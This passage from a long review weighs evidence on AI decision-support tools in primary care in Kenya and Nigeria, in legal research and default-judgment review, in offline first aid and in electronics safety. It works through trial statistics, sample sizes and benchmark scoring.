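The ratings are a poor guide to what officers did with the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. For each visit, they compared the officer's notes from before the request with the response and the final notes. They judged that 99% of responses followed local guidelines and 86% were helpful. Yet officers changed nothing in 917 visits (62%), and made minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%. The review covered only visits that used the full consultation, and officers may have acted more often on the summaries, which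 were more popular.

When officers did respond, the benefit could be considerable. One officer's only diagnosis for a 25-year-old woman was a runny nose. The model flagged blood results that suggested anemia, perhaps from a lack of iron, and the officer added this to the final notes.

The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. This advice reached the final notes in 67 of those visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. In 118 visits, the tool reduced or removed a risk in the officer's original notes. In another 362, the officer kept a potentially harmful plan even though the response contained helpful guidance.

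Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). Those percentages are hard to compare because the first is 67 of the 115 harmful responses, while the second matches 118 of the 547 records in which reviewers had found a safety concern. When the researchers re-examined the responses that had raised major concerns, they found that most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer "adopts" advice like that by doing nothing, but has to change the plan to remove a risk. Much of the difference may therefore come from officers' habit of leaving the plan unchanged.

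### Automatic advice and a campaign to use it

Interviews with staff suggested that confident officers did not press the button even when advice might have helped them, so Penda made version 2 automatic. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow mark offers advice the officer may open, and a red mark shows a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the rollout of version 2 in almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received.

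At first the alerts made little difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red mark unresolved. Penda then coached officers, appointed champions in each clinic and showed officers how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. These later results reflect the tool combined with a management campaign, so a clinic that only installed the software should expect a smaller improvement.

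Independent physicians reviewed 5,666 of the records. For the later period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 50%. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the same kind of records, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may grade notes more generously when another model has influenced them.

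Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final mark for treatment was red and in 34% where it was green. The colour was therefore informative, but an officer who takes green to mean that the plan is safe will often be mistaken.

Correct alerts also failed to prevent some deaths. Early in the rollout, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. The software did not display alerts reliably at that point, and Penda could not determine whether the officer saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after alerts recommending closer examination were generated but not shown to clinicians.

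Eight days after each visit, Penda phoned patients to ask how they were, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its authors work there.

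### The randomized trial

Four days after that study ended, a larger test of patient outcomes began at the same company. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with version 2 and 51 to work without it. This was a cluster-randomized trial, in which whole groups are randomized together, here all the patients of one officer. They used this design because officers could not realistically switch between working with and without AI from one patient to the next.

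The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and nearly everyone answered. Family physicians then decided which events counted as treatment failures. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which officers had used AI.

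Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the assisted group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). For a sample of 2,000 visits, the physicians also graded the notes. The table gives odds ratios for the assisted group compared with the control group, adjusted for differences between officers and clinics:

| | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
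| Hospitalization or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis, as graded from the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Appropriate treatment plan, as graded from the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |

The physicians clearly preferred the assisted officers' diagnoses, notes and plans. The last two rows, which measure specific actions instead of overall quality, show no improvement, although the interval for antibiotics is wide. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

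The comparison may understate the tool's effect on officers who have never used it. By September 2024, officers were using version 1 in nearly half of all visits, and some of the control officers had probably used version 2 until days before the trial. Korom and colleagues found signs that officers learn from the tool. The share of visits in which it raised a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% over ten weeks. If control officers had already learned in this way, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

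### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The treatment failure rate was slightly higher with AI (unadjusted odds ratio 1.08), but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests a benefit. The two ratios probably differ because the patients in each group were distributed differently across clinics. The researchers randomized officers without balancing the groups within each clinic, so at the Zimmerman clinic 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without it.

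An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

AI reduces failures in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most patients treated with AI attended Clinic A, where failures are common, possibly because it serves sicker people.

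The trial's statistical model accounts for this by estimating a separate baseline, called a random intercept, for each clinic and each officer, and measuring the effect of AI against those baselines. In a further analysis, the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the analysis pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics.

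The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, and the researchers had planned to use it. But it depends on the model adjusting correctly for the baselines, so readers should see the raw figures too. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That 23% is the adjusted reduction in the odds (1 − 0.77), and a listener would not guess from it that the assisted group had the higher raw failure rate. Chance could explain both the higher raw rate and the lower adjusted odds.

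### What officers did with urgent alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, a total of 91.8%. They rated it as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases (4.2%) and neutral in 40.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians judged the officer's choice clinically justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

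Officers ignored the alerts in 232 cases. Even if the physicians faulted all of these, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified choices came from officers who followed some or all of the advice. Perhaps these officers made the easy change, such as adding a missing detail to the notes, but not the one that mattered more. Physicians in laboratory-style studies also fail to act on good advice, but here the patients were real and the tool had marked the problem as critical.

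The alerts suggest that the trial may have shown no effect on patients because sound advice often failed to change their treatment enough. It is also possible that treatment did improve and the trial was too small to show the effect on patients.

### How many patients a trial needs

Treatment failure was rare, and rare events require large trials. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group to detect a change from one rate (p₁) to another (p₂):

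n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per group.

A cluster-randomized trial needs more, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and each one adds less new information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying by 1.5:

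| Fall in treatment failures | Patients per group | Patients per group after allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,200 | 69,200 |

The trial had about 4,700 patients per group because the researchers had designed it to detect a drop from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkable result for a tool that comments on notes. Halving the size of the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

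Halving the failure rate would correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.49, which lies outside the trial's interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so an effect that large is unlikely. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% corresponds to 0.75, well inside the interval and close to the trial's estimate. The result is therefore compatible with a benefit that many clinics would want, no benefit, or a slight harm. A separate analysis gives a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Thirteen fewer would be more than half of the failures in the control group, so a large benefit cannot be ruled out completely.

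Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. On the assumptions above, a trial would need almost exactly that many to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.75%. The researchers and their partners discussed extending the trial but decided against it because of cost and logistics.

### Whether better notes are enough

Readers can come away with opposite impressions of the trial. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports the process measures in its headline, while the paper's abstract concludes that AI assistance did not reduce treatment failure. Both are accurate, so the disagreement is about which result should count.

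One argument for process measures is that they can detect improvements that outcome measures would miss. A trial would need about 800 records per group, before allowing for clustering, to detect the fall in treatment errors from 57% to 50% in the quality-improvement study, compared with 10,800 patients to detect the fall in treatment failures. Many illnesses in primary care also clear up whatever the clinician does, and the benefit of treating other illnesses comes too late for a 14-day trial to measure. For example, someone with untreated high blood pressure will usually feel no different two weeks later. If earlier trials have shown that a treatment prevents strokes, researchers can reasonably count how many patients receive it instead of waiting to count strokes.

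Bad care can also improve an outcome measure. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be content with one they do not need. A tool that persuaded officers to stop prescribing unnecessary antibiotics could therefore increase the share of patients who look for care elsewhere.

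The main argument against process measures is that reviewers usually judge care from the notes, which the tool changes directly. By the end of the quality-improvement study, officers with AI wrote a median of 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. Fuller notes can make the same care look better. They may also help the next clinician, but that benefit is separate from better decisions.

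In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this objection at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, so the AI never affected anyone's care. The physician then rated both plans without knowing which was which.

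Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the AI had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

For 59 of the patients, academic doctors also rated the plans, using the records and test results but without meeting the patient. By their ratings, the revisions reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had met these patients rated the same plans and put the reduction at 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues had picked cases in which the clinic physician saw serious potential harm or a large change between the plans, so the figures do not describe typical patients.

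The academic doctors may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and doctors with more training may have better understood the long-term danger. Alternatively, the clinic physicians may have learned from talking to patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to last.

Laboratory tests provided a measure that did not depend on either group. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The AI feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have detected. For these three conditions, at least, the revised plans were not clearly better, despite what the records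 suggested.

The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third. They chose recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than chance. If officers in Kenya select advice in the same way, raising the share of good advice would help them more than being free to reject bad advice does.

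The physicians who graded the Kenyan trial had not met the patients either. Their ratings are good evidence that officers with AI recorded better diagnoses and plans, but weaker evidence that patients received better care. The figures for antibiotics and blood pressure did not change, which is a reason to doubt that care improved. Counts of specific actions with a proven benefit would be more convincing than general ratings, especially if someone checked them against a test result or an examination of the patient.

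Other studies show a similar gap between process and outcome. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found fairly consistent gains in workflow but limited and inconsistent effects on patients' health. It also cites analyses of older, rule-based systems that found the same pattern. The review covers research up to June 2025, a year before the results of the Kenyan trial appeared, and every randomized trial in it had a high risk of bias. None of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, so they cannot show at which step the benefit was lost.

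A randomized trial may use real medical records without measuring patient outcomes. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 past patients with or without a Google system. Specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Nobody treated a patient on the basis of these assessments, so the trial could not show whether fewer errors would improve patients' health.

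How much proof a clinic needs also depends on the cost of the tool. The model behind AI Consult cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial, or $40 per 1,000 patients. The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which would mean $8 in model fees for each failure prevented. If the true effect on patients is zero, the $40 would pay only for better notes. Spending on antibiotics was also 15 cents lower per patient in the assisted group, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

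The officers' time could cost far more than the model. The median visit in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups, but in the quality-improvement study it was 3.4 minutes longer with AI. Over 1,000 visits, that would add 57 hours of officers' work, in clinics where, as one officer told NPR, the team may see five or six patients an hour.

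## Tests in law, engineering and emergency work

The researchers in Kenya could phone patients two weeks after a visit and ask whether they had recovered, but a lawyer whose case settles may never learn whether a piece of research was right, and an engineer who gives sound advice about a voltage limit sees nothing happen. Methods from medicine therefore work better in some of these fields than in others. Legal researchers have run randomized trials, while the tests of first-aid and electronics advice scored answers that nobody acted on.

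### Legal tools that often fail to answer

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial retrieval tools that American lawyers use to look up the law. They asked each tool 202 questions, which they registered in advance so they could not pick ones the tools were known to fail. Eighty were about general legal research, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on a change in the law. The rest were about simple facts or contained a mistaken assumption.

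The researchers sorted the answers into three groups. An accurate answer is correct and cites sources that support it. An incomplete answer is either a refusal or a correct answer without citations. A hallucinated answer contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support what it says.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
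| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it answered only one question in five accurately. Its hallucination rate was low mainly because it so often failed to answer. It searches practice guides written by its publisher's lawyers, not court rulings and statutes, so it often had nothing to base an answer on. Excluding incomplete answers, almost half of its answers were hallucinated.

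This scoring does not catch every omission. Magesh and colleagues counted a partly correct answer as correct, so an answer that named two of three exceptions to a rule and cited a source for them would count as accurate. They also grouped correct but uncited answers with refusals, although a lawyer can do more with an uncited answer than with no answer.

Some of the false answers were hard to spot. Lexis+ AI stated that a new Missouri law made unauthorized camping on state land a crime, and cited a real case in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down. Checking only that the cited case exists, as Lotan and colleagues did for OpenEvidence's references, would not reveal the error. Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it, perhaps because the software suppresses citations to such cases. Lawyers then have no citation to check for the claims most likely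 to be wrong.

The percentages describe products from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test.

### Later tests of legal research

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers in its report *VLAIR*, published in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and readiness to share with a client or colleague 10%.

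The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. When the products gave an answer, ChatGPT and the legal products were both 80% accurate, but the legal products scored six points higher for their sources.

The lawyers had fewer zero-scoring answers than the AI products. They tended to lose points for short answers that left out part of the reference answer, as physicians may have done on HealthBench Professional. Clients sometimes need a short answer, but only a tenth of the score could reward that.

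The report gives two average margins that are hard to reconcile with its other results. Vals AI states that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. Those margins would put the products about 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), whereas the other results put the lead at 5 to 9 points.

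Vendors could also withdraw before publication. Ambrogi (2025), in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, points out that the three biggest AI legal research platforms did not take part. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a newer test, is much harder to pass. Models search case law and the web for up to three hours per question, and a model judge grades each answer against a rubric written by practicing lawyers. The rubric lists only points that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average, and an answer must include all of them to pass. On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 55.8%, and three models tied for second with 55.3%. The published percentages fit a set of 208 questions, so the gap is probably a single question.

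Vals AI chose this rule because a legal answer that seems reliable but omits a critical point may do more damage than one that is simply wrong. The rule also makes scores look low. An answer that needs nine points and has an independent 83% chance of including each will include all nine only 19% of the time (0.83⁹). To pass 56% of the time, it needs about a 94% chance on each point.

In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) describe a similar gap on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. In one independent evaluation, the best model without added software met about 83% of the individual criteria. In another, the leading system fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks, up from 7% five months earlier. Zhang and colleagues work for a company that publishes competing benchmarks, but these figures come from other evaluators.

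Which of the two scores better reflects usefulness depends on the user. A junior lawyer who forwards the answer unchecked needs it to contain every required point. An experienced lawyer who would notice a missing point may get most of the benefit from an answer with eight out of nine. Neither score accounts for the work of reading and checking the answer. The lawyers' reference answers average 536 words, and most models write far more.

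### Law students working with AI

Randomized trials can measure how long work takes, which benchmarks leave out. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better. If usefulness is defined to subtract effort, saving time without lowering quality is a benefit.

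A second trial also found gains in quality. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six assignments. Each student did two without AI, two with the retrieval tool Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, the researchers graded accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, and students did better work with AI on four of the six assignments.

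*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that Vincent AI mainly made students faster and had more modest effects on quality. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with Vincent AI contained false content about as often as work done without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new falsehoods. A single quality grade could hide that trade-off, because better analysis can offset an invented case in the total score, though it would not do so in court.

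Students may also learn from the AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz discusses a later trial in which students who used AI early in a project did better afterwards, even without it. This learning could carry over between conditions in trials where each student works both with and without AI.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, measured decisions instead of written work. When a person who is sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, and the debtor may lose part of their wages. Court staff are supposed to check the creditor's paperwork first, and at the Superior Court of Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted. They found that 4% should not have been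 granted because of a major defect, and 10% should have been for a smaller amount.

The team built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks each legal requirement, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and quotes the passages it relies on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case.

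| | Average accuracy over the seven requirements |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88.4% |
| Assistant alone | 92.7% |
| Students with the assistant | 93.7% |

Worledge and colleagues found that assistance raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points (a relative gain of 6.0%) and cut the time per requirement by 26%. Students with the assistant scored one point higher than the assistant alone, whereas the physicians in the NOHARM trial scored lower than leading models. The students' lead could be due to chance, but even a tie would mean that they made good use of the advice.

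The form of the task probably helped, because a student can compare a quoted date with the original page in seconds, while finding that date in about 55 pages takes much longer. A physician has no similarly quick way to judge whether a treatment plan suits the patient. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly.

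The most important improvement does not show up in average accuracy. One requirement is that the creditor must not ask for more money than the original complaint did. Accuracy on this requirement rose only from 90% to 91%, but the published rates imply that students working alone missed 7 of 18 violations, while those with the assistant missed one. Wrongly rejected requests rose from about 13 to 18, which nearly cancelled out the gain. A missed violation means a judgment against the debtor for too much money, whereas a wrongly rejected request usually means a delay for the creditor.

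### First aid without an ambulance

In most tests of medical advice, telling someone to call an ambulance is a safe answer. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) describes a first-aid assistant designed for places where that advice does not help, such as a boat or a town after an earthquake. It runs on a phone without a network connection.

They wrote 41 emergency questions with reference answers based on the guidelines of the Australian and New Zealand Committee on Resuscitation. Four model judges scored every answer from 0 to 5:

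| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Correct, complete and clear enough to follow alone |
| 4 | Safe, with small gaps |
| 3 | Lacks one or two important steps |
| 2 | Too general or incomplete |
| 1 | Dangerous or misleading |
| 0 | Wrong or empty |

An answer that only says to call emergency services scores at most 2, because it leaves the person with nothing to do until help arrives. An answer that breaks any of twelve safety rules scores 0 or 1, however good the rest of it is. Some forbid dangerous actions, such as giving water to an unconscious person or removing a tourniquet. Others cover dangerous omissions, such as leaving out rescue breaths for a drowning victim, or not switching to a tourniquet when a wounded limb needs one and pressure has clearly failed.

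The scale therefore penalizes errors of both commission and omission, and good advice elsewhere in an answer cannot offset a dangerous error. On WHBench, by contrast, an answer could fail both safety criteria and still score 86.7%. The cap on referrals is also stricter than the rubric Gemini applied in IatroBench, because this assistant is meant for places where help may be unavailable.

To check the judges, the researchers mixed in 45 answers whose quality or faults were already known. These included the reference answers, bare instructions to call for help, fluent but empty replies, and six answers with a planted dangerous instruction. All four judges scored every one in the expected range.

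The assistant itself did poorly:

| | Mean score | Answers that at least one judge flagged as unsafe | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.26 | 16 of 41 | 134 |
| Trained on first-aid questions | 2.34 | 9 of 41 | 43 |
| Trained, with retrieval | 2.51 | 8 of 41 | 43 |

The judges gave even the best version no scores of 5, and 13.4% of its scores were 0 or 1. When asked about a forearm still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure, the trained model recommended pressing for another 10 to 20 minutes and never mentioned a tourniquet. The reply contains no invented facts, but a patient treated this way could bleed to death.

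Salvi and colleagues also tried a filter that replaced answers flagged as unsafe with a generic message to keep the person still and watch their breathing. The mean score barely changed, at 2.32. The filter can withhold bad advice, but the replacement cannot score above 2 because it does not tell the user how to treat the injury.

The model has about two billion parameters and is far weaker than current leading models, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in an emergency when an internet connection is available. The scores also depend on the choice of guideline. The Australian and New Zealand guidelines recommend back blows and chest thrusts for choking, so an answer that recommends abdominal thrusts (the Heimlich maneuver) breaks a safety rule, even though first-aid courses in the United States teach them. A medical professional graded 40 of the answers and ranked the versions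 in the same order as the judges, but the same person had also reviewed the reference answers.

Nobody tried to follow the advice, so the test did not measure whether a frightened bystander would understand it or follow it correctly. On a Pixel 7 Pro phone, the first words appeared after about 7 seconds and the full answer after 15.

### When the useful answer is a question

An engineer may ask whether an operation is safe without giving the number needed to answer. The useful reply is then to ask for that number. *BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) includes this case in a test about development boards, the small circuit boards that engineers and hobbyists use to build electronic devices. A 9-volt supply is safe for one Arduino board, which accepts 6 to 16 volts, but exceeds the 5.5-volt limit of another.

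The test has 298 scenarios, and a model must label each one safe, unsafe or "insufficient-info". In 41 of them, the researchers deliberately left out the quantity needed to decide between safe and unsafe. They set the correct labels by comparing each scenario with limits in the manufacturers' documents. Anyone can recompute the labels from the same documents, which is impossible for a physician's rating of a treatment plan.

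Of the six small open models tested, the most accurate got 69.1% right when it was given the board's limits and told to reason in four steps. Always answering "unsafe" would have scored 48.3%. On the 41 scenarios with missing information, the same model was right only 8 times (19.5%), and two of the other models were never right. A single accuracy score would not show how rarely these models recognize that they lack the information to answer.

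Giving the models the limits and the reasoning steps also cut the average share of unsafe operations they approved from 66.3% to 24.7%, but it raised the average share of safe operations they rejected from 35.4% to 48.2%. An engineer would usually accept some needless rejections to avoid a burnt-out board or a fire. But if a tool rejects almost half of all safe operations, its users will probably learn to ignore its warnings.

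Responses with the right label often gave flawed explanations. A model judge checked whether the explanations in 216 sampled responses picked the right rule and quantity, compared them properly and drew the right conclusion. Only 13.4% passed all four checks, and 62.8% of the responses with the right label failed at least one. Someone who used the explanation to check the answer would often be checking the wrong limit.

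None of the models has more than 12 billion parameters, so stronger models may do much better. The scoring also doesn't fully measure usefulness. A model gets full credit for the label "insufficient-info" even if it does not say what is missing, but an engineer needs to know which quantity to measure. Medical benchmarks based on lists of actions have the opposite problem, because a necessary question gets no credit if it is not on the list.

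### Whether a benchmark counts as safety evidence

Engineers who build hazardous systems have to make a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model judge could provide evidence for one. They consider tasks such as updating the schedules that control when crews can enter parts of a nuclear facility. They argue that generic benchmarks have no value as evidence in most safety-critical settings, because how serious an error is depends on where it occurs. For example, a missing event in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident, may be harmless in one branch and fatal in another.

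Results from other professions support part of this argument. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in OpenAI's comparison on HealthBench Professional, but ranked 36th of 91 models on Legal Research Bench, almost nine points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital's reason for choosing a model may therefore not apply to a law firm. The two tests also differ in tools and scoring, so these results do not prove that Astra is worse at law than at medicine. "No weight" is too strong for choosing which tools to test further, since a model that fails a general test of its field is a poor candidate.

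In a medical example, one AI agent assesses the risks of an operation, other agents acting as specialists write their own assessments, and a model judge compares them. Coverage of the specialists' risks counts for 30% of the score, coverage of critical items for 30%, correctness for 20%, and priorities and recommended actions for 10% each. An assessment that misses one critical item gets at most 0.4 out of 1 for critical items. It could still score 82 out of 100 if everything else were perfect (30 + 0.3 × 40 + 20 + 10 + 10), so the system caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person.

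The cap works only if one of the agents notices the risk. Suppose a patient once took bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs vulnerable to the high levels of oxygen used during anesthesia. If neither the first agent nor the specialists mention it, they agree perfectly and the score is high. Clegg and colleagues therefore maintain that only a person comparing the answer with the source material can find omissions. They report no error rates, so the example doesn't show how often this weakness would matter.

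NOHARM's judge could find omissions automatically because specialists had already listed the right actions for each case. No such list exists for a new patient or a new nuclear work schedule. A model judge can therefore count omissions when researchers test a tool, but professionals using the tool cannot rely on the judge to catch them.

Neither BoardSafety nor Clegg and colleagues' example measured engineers making decisions with AI. Having NASA experts review answers about their own papers came closer, but the experts already knew the answers.

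### What each profession gives researchers to measure

Graders need an agreed answer to compare with. How well they agree with each other seems to depend more on what they are asked to judge than on their profession. Two graders in the test of legal research tools agreed well (kappa 0.77), and annotators in the Los Angeles study had kappas between 0.50 and 0.77 on the five requirements where some cases failed. Physicians in Real-POCQi agreed far less. This does not mean that law is more settled than medicine, because the legal graders were mostly checking statements against documents, and physicians who matched answers to a list for NOHARM agreed about as well as the legal graders.

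Some legal questions have no agreed answer until a court decides them. On Legal Research Bench, models passed 20.7% of the questions that required them to reconcile conflicting sources, compared with 28.4% of all questions. In electronics, by contrast, the manufacturer's limit settles most questions. First aid has written guidelines, but they differ between countries.

Court outcomes are easy to find, but they are a poor standard of correctness. The Los Angeles court granted all 92 default judgments requested in one part of the sample, although six of the cases had major defects. A study that treated the court's decisions as correct would have marked students wrong for finding those defects. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often than others. The reason could be bad advice, or that AI helps people file weak claims they would otherwise have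 dropped.

In first aid, the outcome is often clear within minutes, but researchers cannot plan emergencies or leave some victims without help. They could instead have volunteers treat a mannequin with help from either an AI assistant or an ordinary first-aid app. This would measure what the volunteers do rather than what the assistant answers, but it would not measure whether real patients survive.

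The events also have to be frequent enough for a study to detect a difference. In the Los Angeles study, students working alone caught 8 of 11 defects that should have prevented a judgment, and students with the assistant caught 9. Confirming a difference that size would take about 330 such defects per group, by the formula used for the Kenyan trial. Since these defects appeared in 11 of 204 reviews, each group would need about 6,100 reviews, or about 510 students reviewing 12 cases each.

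The court handles up to 30,000 requests a year, so a trial there could reach the total of 12,200 cases in about five months. Establishing the right answers would be harder. The researchers' assistants took 14 minutes to annotate a case, so annotating each one just once would take about 2,900 hours.

Serious industrial accidents are too rare at any single plant for this approach to work. Engineers can instead create dangerous scenarios, as Yang and colleagues did for 144 of their 298 scenarios. This gives enough failures to compare tools, but an operator would still need records of real questions to estimate how often a tool's mistakes would endanger anyone.
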